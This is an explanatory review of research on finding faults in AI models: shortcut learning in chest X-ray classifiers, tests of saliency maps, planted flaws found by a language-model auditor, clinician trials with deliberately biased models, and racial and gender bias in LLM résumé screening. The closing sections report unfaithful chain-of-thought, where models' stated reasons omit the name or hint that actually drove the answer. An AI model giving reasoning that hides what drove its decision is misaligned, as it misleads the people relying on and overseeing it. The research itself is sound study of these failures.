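A patient whose X-ray a model misreads may never find out, whereas an applicant refused by a bank at least knows about the refusal. Somebody else therefore has to find the model's fault, preferably before a hospital starts using it. Researchers have investigated image models that had learned shortcuts, and they have also planted faults in models to see which methods would find them.

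### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them on a third. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

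The first figure is surprisingly high, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The AUC measures how often a network scores a sick patient above a healthy one. When the two hospitals' images are pooled, nearly three quarters of the possible pairs match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and scored patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

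A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The images therefore revealed their source, but the pneumonia network might not have used that information. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but all four unbalanced training sets gave the same pattern.

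The researchers established all this without explaining the network. They also drew heat maps for the network that identified hospitals, and these highlighted a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token, as the heat maps might suggest, would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

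### COVID-19 in the corner of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly.

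The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, presumably meaning half of their margin above the 0.5 that guessing would score. Models trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first collection, although the positive and negative Valencia images came from the same region.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers first drew heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed markers and altered the image's borders too.

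Finally, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the model again. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is the strongest evidence that the model used the markers. The test needed only query access to the model, although the heat maps had suggested where to look.

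The researchers conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs. Patients with this condition often already have a chest tube when they are X-rayed, so a model that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. The asthma rule arose in a similar way, because those records also show patients whom doctors have already treated. A test on untreated patients would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to run it.

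DeGrave and colleagues thought clinical use of these COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent, according to the Allen School (2021), where they work. In the same source, Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

Developers can sometimes find a shortcut before there is a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but found neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. It can detect only the shortcuts that someone chose to test for.

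### How heat maps work, and whether they depend on the model

A heat map of this kind, or *saliency map*, is a feature attribution with one number per pixel. The simplest version is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

S is the model's score for a diagnosis and x is the image. Each pixel gets a slope of the score, as income and debt did in the loan example, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 slopes. Other methods try to make the map of slopes less noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated gradients starts from a reference image, usually a blank one, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up the slopes along the way. DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients with many reference images, all COVID-negative X-rays.

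In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each step. By the end the network is guessing, so a map that hasn't changed can't describe anything the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that the network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

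The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights larger regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels was no longer related to the original. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations of a network whose learned weights had been replaced with random ones.

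*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the original tests depends on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original tests therefore show that a plausible-looking map is weak evidence, but not that guided backpropagation is always useless.

Comparing heat maps with doctors' judgments has a different weakness. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. But a map that highlights the wrong area could mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that the model really relies on that area, and only the first is a fault of the explanation.

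### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts to test whether an explanation can alert someone who doesn't already suspect one. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its prediction to the planted answer for more than 85% of them.

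They scored the similarity between maps, with 1 meaning identical. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's gradient maps scored 0.65 against an ideal map showing only the tag, so someone who knew about the tag could have confirmed that the model relied on it. But a sound model's maps scored 0.56 on the same comparison, so they also highlighted the tag, even though that model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the tag, a user could have noticed a problem only by comparing the faulty model's maps with those of a sound model, which a real user wouldn't have.

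They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, they tried a list of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The median answers were:

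| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for an unknown shortcut. This slightly overstates their results, since SmoothGrad and TCAV did make people without a warning less enthusiastic about the faulty model than about the sound one. Still, a median rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from installing the faulty model. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different measure and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

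Results like these made some doctors and computer scientists sceptical. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is deciding about a particular patient. They think thorough validation, at the developer's hospital and elsewhere, should come first, and they warn against making explanation a condition of clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues do want explanation to be a condition, but for a developer examining a whole model, not a doctor with one patient, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In the COVID-19 case, validation revealed a problem and the explanations helped to identify it.

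### What newer methods can do

Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a healthy person's X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy mostly unchanged. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When the researchers ran the original and edited images through four existing models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others in all four. For example, adding fluid in the lungs could change the score for a hernia. The editing program may have caused some of this, because an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other diseases. Still, training on the edited images along with real ones improved a model's AUC at outside hospitals for five of six diseases.

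RoentMod still tests only the changes that somebody asks for. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) try to remove that limit by testing tens of thousands of words at once. A second model estimates how well each word describes each image. The method then finds the direction in the examined model's activations that corresponds to each word, and calculates how the diagnosis would change if the activations moved that way. In tests on simple shapes and colours, the researchers trained models to treat a feature as evidence against an answer, then examined them with images in which the feature was correlated with that answer. Their method correctly identified whether the feature counted for or against the answer 92% of the time, against 18% for a method that only compared the images with the model's answers.

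This result doesn't quite show that internal access is better than query access, since the method that did worse only observed correlations. Someone with query access can also change the feature and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The new method also failed for features that concern position in the image, which heat maps show well.

Language models may take over some of the inspection. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents look at sets of X-rays, each set highlighted to show where one internal feature responds most strongly. They judge whether the feature concerns a collapsed lung or something irrelevant. The experiment recreates Zech's example, since every collapsed lung in the training data comes with a chest drain.

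### Thirty-two stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave the whole job of finding faults to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models. They used records from a 1990s trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Half the models predict death within six months and half predict death or dependency, using 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

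A flaw is an extra term δ(x) that they added to the model's log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

For an *under-predicted group*, δ is −1 for patients with a combination of features, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A patient in this group with a 30% risk then gets a score of about 14%. For a *reversed risk factor*, δ is minus twice the factor's original effect, so if drowsiness used to add 0.8, it now subtracts 0.8. For an *implausible step*, the log-odds jump by 1 in either direction at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

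The auditor could only write and run Python code, which included a command that returned the model's predictions for any patients the auditor invented. It never saw the model's weights or the patients' records or outcomes. Its instructions defined the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. It audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes.

A program judged the reports by rules the researchers had set before training any model. A report of an under-predicted group counted as a match if at least half of the patients in the reported and planted groups combined were in both, and if the reported error was at least as large as −0.5. A report of a reversal had to name the right factor. A report of a step had to name the right input and direction, and give a cut-off close to the planted one.

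| Planted flaw | Audits by GPT-6 Astra that found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

That makes 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the model with the smallest planted reversal. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

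The script in the last column was an ordinary program that also used only queries. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and gave it a list of established risk factors to check for reversals. The language model had to supply that medical knowledge itself. The script's perfect record shows that finding these flaws doesn't require a language model if you know what to look for.

### Too many alarms

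The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed, whereas the researchers had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or group error had to average at least 0.25, and a factor reported as reversed had to lower the risk on average.

Most of the failed reports had some basis in the model. When Liu and Yang looked again, 412 described a real effect that was too small to pass, nearly always a step in one of the tree-based models, whose curves consist of steps. The typical size was 0.15, enough to move a risk from 20% to about 22.5%. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, matched nothing that the program could find. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% failure rate.

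When a model had a serious flaw, the auditor nearly always listed it first. But 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only six of them. The lists for clean models were also longer, with 17 problems on average compared with 10 for flawed models. A hospital wouldn't know in advance which kind of model it had, so it would have to check each report, which it can do by running the model again. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check them before a person reads them.

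Claims about patients need to be checked against data. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that were more dangerous together than separately. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The auditor may have described the models correctly, but much of what a flexible model learns beyond the known risk factors is noise.

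### Queries, weights and the limits of the test

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks, this time giving the auditor the weights. The auditor wrote a formula to describe each network, and they measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces. R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. In their earlier study of simulated networks, the language model also described and audited the networks equally well with or without the weights.

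This makes sense for small networks. An auditor who has the weights can compute the output for any patient, but query access gives the same outputs, and with 25 inputs an auditor can try many patients. In the stroke study, however, the auditor had the weights only for clean networks, so the study didn't test whether weights help to find a planted flaw.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that someone who can query a model of this size can find large faults of these kinds without seeing inside it. It also shows that readable models have no advantage here, since the auditor found every flaw in the boosted trees and neural networks and missed only one, in a logistic regression, which is a readable model.

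It is less clear how far this extends. An auditor can easily vary twenty-five named inputs one at a time, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, and a large language model accepts any text. The flaws were artificial, mostly large, and of kinds described in the instructions. The auditor also had no outcome data, so it could only notice predictions that looked medically wrong or didn't fit the rest of the model. If a model underestimated everyone's risk by the same amount, its curves would look normal, and only comparing its predictions with actual deaths would reveal the error.

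### The auditor's formula as an explanation

Although the auditor never looked inside the models, it did produce explanations of them. Each audit ended with a surrogate, a formula meant to reproduce the whole model:

log-odds ≈ constant + Σ b × (input) + Σ c × max(input − k, 0) + Σ d × (input₁ × input₂)

The second sum lets a curve bend at the value k, and the third lets two inputs interact. The formula is a post-hoc explanation in the full sense, because it is readable and anyone who can query the model can check it. It was quite faithful, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term formula that the researchers fitted by a standard method.

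But the typical surrogate had 128 terms, and Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could take it in at a glance. A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss the fault that matters. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 1, and a surrogate is perfect except that it misses a flaw that lowers the log-odds by 1 for 2% of patients. Its R² is still about 0.98. A doctor treating one of those patients would get more from a single sentence about the flaw, and the auditor usually put such a sentence at the top of its list of problems.

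## Doctors given a biased model with explanations

Even a careful audit will miss some faults, and many rules rely on the model's user to catch the rest. The Wisconsin justices let judges consult COMPAS as long as they had other reasons for the sentence. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues explain in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a medical model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

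Rules like these are based on the assumption that someone who sees an explanation can tell when the model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that assumption in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

### Heat maps that pointed at the bones

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. In an online survey, each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

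They diagnosed the first two patients without help, which gave the researchers a baseline. For the next six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Three of these patients came with scores from a sound model and three with scores from a deliberately biased one, as BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, sets out. One biased model, for example, gave a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or over. (For the ninth patient, the advice came from an imaginary colleague.)

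The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heat maps along with the scores, while the other 231 saw only the scores. The maps for the biased models should have been a giveaway. When the pneumonia score depended on age, the map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, outside the lungs. The Hospitalist reports the results, here in percentage points:

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
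|---|---|---|
| Sound model, change from baseline | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model, change from baseline | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Out of every 100 judgments, clinicians got 73 right on their own, about 62 right with the biased model, and about 64 right with the biased model and its heat maps. The improvement of about two from the heat maps was not statistically significant. Without explanations, most of the drop in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

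Jabbour had expected participants to notice the highlighted bones and ignore the score. The trial doesn't show why they didn't, but heat maps take a lot of interpretation. Abgrall and colleagues point out that they show which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. A clinician who sees highlighted ribs has to guess that the model is estimating age, realise that it is using age as a substitute for signs of disease, and then diagnose the patient without the score. The trial didn't include a written explanation such as "this model gives high scores to nearly everyone over 80", which would have been much easier to use.

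The fault is also hard to see from a single patient's case, because many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. Anyone who compared the model's scores for older and younger patients would have noticed the pattern without a heat map.

### How far the trial reaches

The trial was a survey, so participants couldn't examine the patient or order another test, and nobody came to harm if they were wrong. Each participant saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to learn how a model behaved. They were younger than clinicians in general and had little training in reading heat maps. The trial tested one kind of explanation, and its results don't rule out a small benefit from that kind. It is still good evidence against the hope that heat maps will enable ordinary clinicians to catch a biased model.

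Heat maps don't seem to add much to a sound model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding the heat maps was not statistically significant.

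### Readable models and missed mistakes

A heat map may simply be a poor explanation, so it helps to look at experiments in which people saw the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on New York apartment prices, with 3,800 people in total, which Nigam Shah cites against readable models. Some people saw the weights of the linear model that helped them estimate prices, others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Apart from these differences, people saw the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

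People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, and so predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the national level, gave the same result.

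The most likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. It also disappeared in an experiment where people estimated every price before seeing the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights and found its weakness, so they knew to test an apartment with too many bathrooms. The same readable model helped people looking for its faults but hindered people pricing one apartment after another. Caruana's doctors were also inspecting a model, rather than treating a patient, when they spotted the asthma rule.

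### Agreeing more, whether or not the model is right

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of them the model was much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy.

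As an invented example, suppose someone disagrees with a model on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 24 of them. An explanation persuades her to switch to the model's answer on 10 of the 30, chosen at random. On average she gains eight right answers and loses two, although she has learned nothing about when to trust the model. If the model had been right on only 15 of the 30, she would have gained five and lost five on average.

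Bansal and colleagues therefore used models about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. No explanation, even one written by experts, made people significantly more accurate in any task than seeing only the model's answer and confidence.

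The average doesn't show that, for the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes. In a sample of 409 participants' comments, only 17 mentioned using an explanation to check the model's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to skim the text faster.

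In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Because the experiments used different tasks and models, comparing them gives weaker evidence about explanations than a trial that randomly assigns them. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that Jabbour's result is peculiar to chest X-rays.

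### Suspecting bias without finding the errors

A person who checks a model may also be expected to stop discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same recommendations. Six were wrong in ways that followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Some people saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", some saw them on words related to gender, such as "husband", and others saw no highlights.

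In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when the highlights concerned gender than when they concerned the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. Participants had correctly learned that the model relied on gender, but they couldn't tell from this which recommendations were wrong. Job-related highlights led people to rely on the model in ways that reinforced the stereotyped errors. An auditor could have rejected the model because of the gendered words, but the participants could only accept or reject one recommendation at a time.

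Results on loans are also mixed. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations made people's predictions less equal between men and women overall, though they helped some people correct the model's bias.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Forty-eight people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were balanced between groups, and adding the chart reduced bias only marginally further. The researchers had produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so the chart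 may have reminded people to be fair, but it can't have informed them about a real model.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that people rarely study an AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of its competence. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

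| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% |

The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so a glance at the photograph would have revealed the mistake. Even so, of the people who saw the suggestion right away, hardly any chose correctly. Since no group saw suggestions without explanations, we can't tell whether the explanations made things worse, but they clearly didn't prevent the problem.

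Making people think first recovered less than half of the loss, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. When participants also had to pick the best substitute, only those who enjoy mental effort did significantly better on the meals the AI got wrong.

It is uncertain whether hospitals should copy this. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who decides first may be better protected from bad advice but benefit less from good advice.

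### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to assess than a heat map. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it, called a chain of thought.

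The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval of 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give little support to that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis and its reasons were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare answer. The reasoning seems to have helped in other ways. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't, so that group got better advice. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more readily when reasoning came with them, even if the reasoning contained errors. The advantage of step-by-step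 reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but it was no longer significant in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

The list of five diagnoses was worse. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong. GPT-4, an old model by 2026, was more accurate alone than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* describes an earlier trial with a similar gap. Physicians who could use GPT-4, and could ask it for as many reasons as they liked, had a median score of 76, compared with 74 for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 92.

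In a 2025 experiment outside medicine, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect, as Bansal also found. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

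Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe what influenced the model. Even with a perfectly faithful list of influential words, the reader may still have to judge the whole review again.

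Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a version of this idea the same year, in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw its route. In hard mazes, those who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who saw only the answer. Checking a marked route for walls takes far less effort than solving a hard maze. In easy mazes the route made no difference to this, presumably because people could solve those themselves almost as quickly as they could check the route. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to use or when they earned more for being right.

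This explains much of the other evidence. Bansal's participants rarely used the written arguments about exam questions to check the answers, and the researchers suggest this was because checking an argument about a hard question takes too much work. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that lists of important inputs made people rely more on a model whether it was right or wrong, while examples of similar cases helped people and the model together do better than either alone. An example comes with a known outcome, so a person can compare the cases instead of assessing the model's weights.

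Even when checking is easy, people need a reason to do it. Buçinca's participants could have compared the list of ingredients with the photograph in a few seconds, but most evidently didn't. The warning about odd apartments gave people such a reason.

Some answers also can't be checked when the model gives them. A radiologist can examine the spot where a model reports a fracture, but a judge can't check at sentencing whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, and a doctor can't check in advance whether a stroke patient will die within six months. For predictions like these, an explanation can at most make it easier to check the inputs, such as the number of arrests on file.

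## Language models screening job applicants

A language model that screens job applications can write a paragraph defending each decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such paragraphs would reveal racial or gender bias in a model's hiring decisions. The decisions were biased, but the paragraphs did not reveal the bias.

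### What a company description changed

The researchers gave a model 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They submitted each résumé several times, changing only the name, email address and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

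Earlier researchers had found that such instructions removed nearly all bias, and Karvonen and Marks got the same result with a simple prompt. They then added details a real employer might include: the company's name (Meta), the job's location, and what Meta's careers page says about its culture. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than white candidates with the same résumé, averaged over the four instructions.

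| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. The direction was the same with descriptions of General Motors and of Palantir, a software company. The researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page in case it explained the result, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Nobody has established the cause. One plausible guess is that developers overcorrected when they trained their models against the opposite bias.

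Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap mostly disappeared, though GPT-4o's was still nearly 4 points. The gap returned, at 5 to 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could easily add a line like that without realizing it needs testing.

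The prompts still weren't very realistic, because they barely described the job. A real advertisement lists duties and requirements, which might reduce the effect of an applicant's name. The figures show that we can't rely on a simple test that finds no bias, but they don't measure the bias at any actual employer.

### The same résumé with opposite reasons

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read it. *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, their summary of the work, reports that they examined over 1,000 responses and found no sign of racial or gender bias in the stated reasons. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. Its decision depended on the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, but there was no acknowledgment of this in its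 reasoning for any of them.

In one pair, the résumé describes about twenty years of military IT work and an electrical engineering degree. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, on the grounds that her experience and leadership made her "interview-worthy despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing an outdated résumé format, a mostly military and government background, and no experience at a modern technology company. The two explanations list nearly the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in the weight given to each, so someone who read only the rejection would find nothing wrong with it.

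### How to test a stated reason

Comparing the two texts applies a general test for faithfulness. The researcher changes something in the input that shouldn't affect the answer, checks whether the answer changes, and if it does, checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the influence.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote an argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they conclude that a chain of thought doesn't make a model transparent, because the process that produces the explanation is also opaque.

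In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rate can depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

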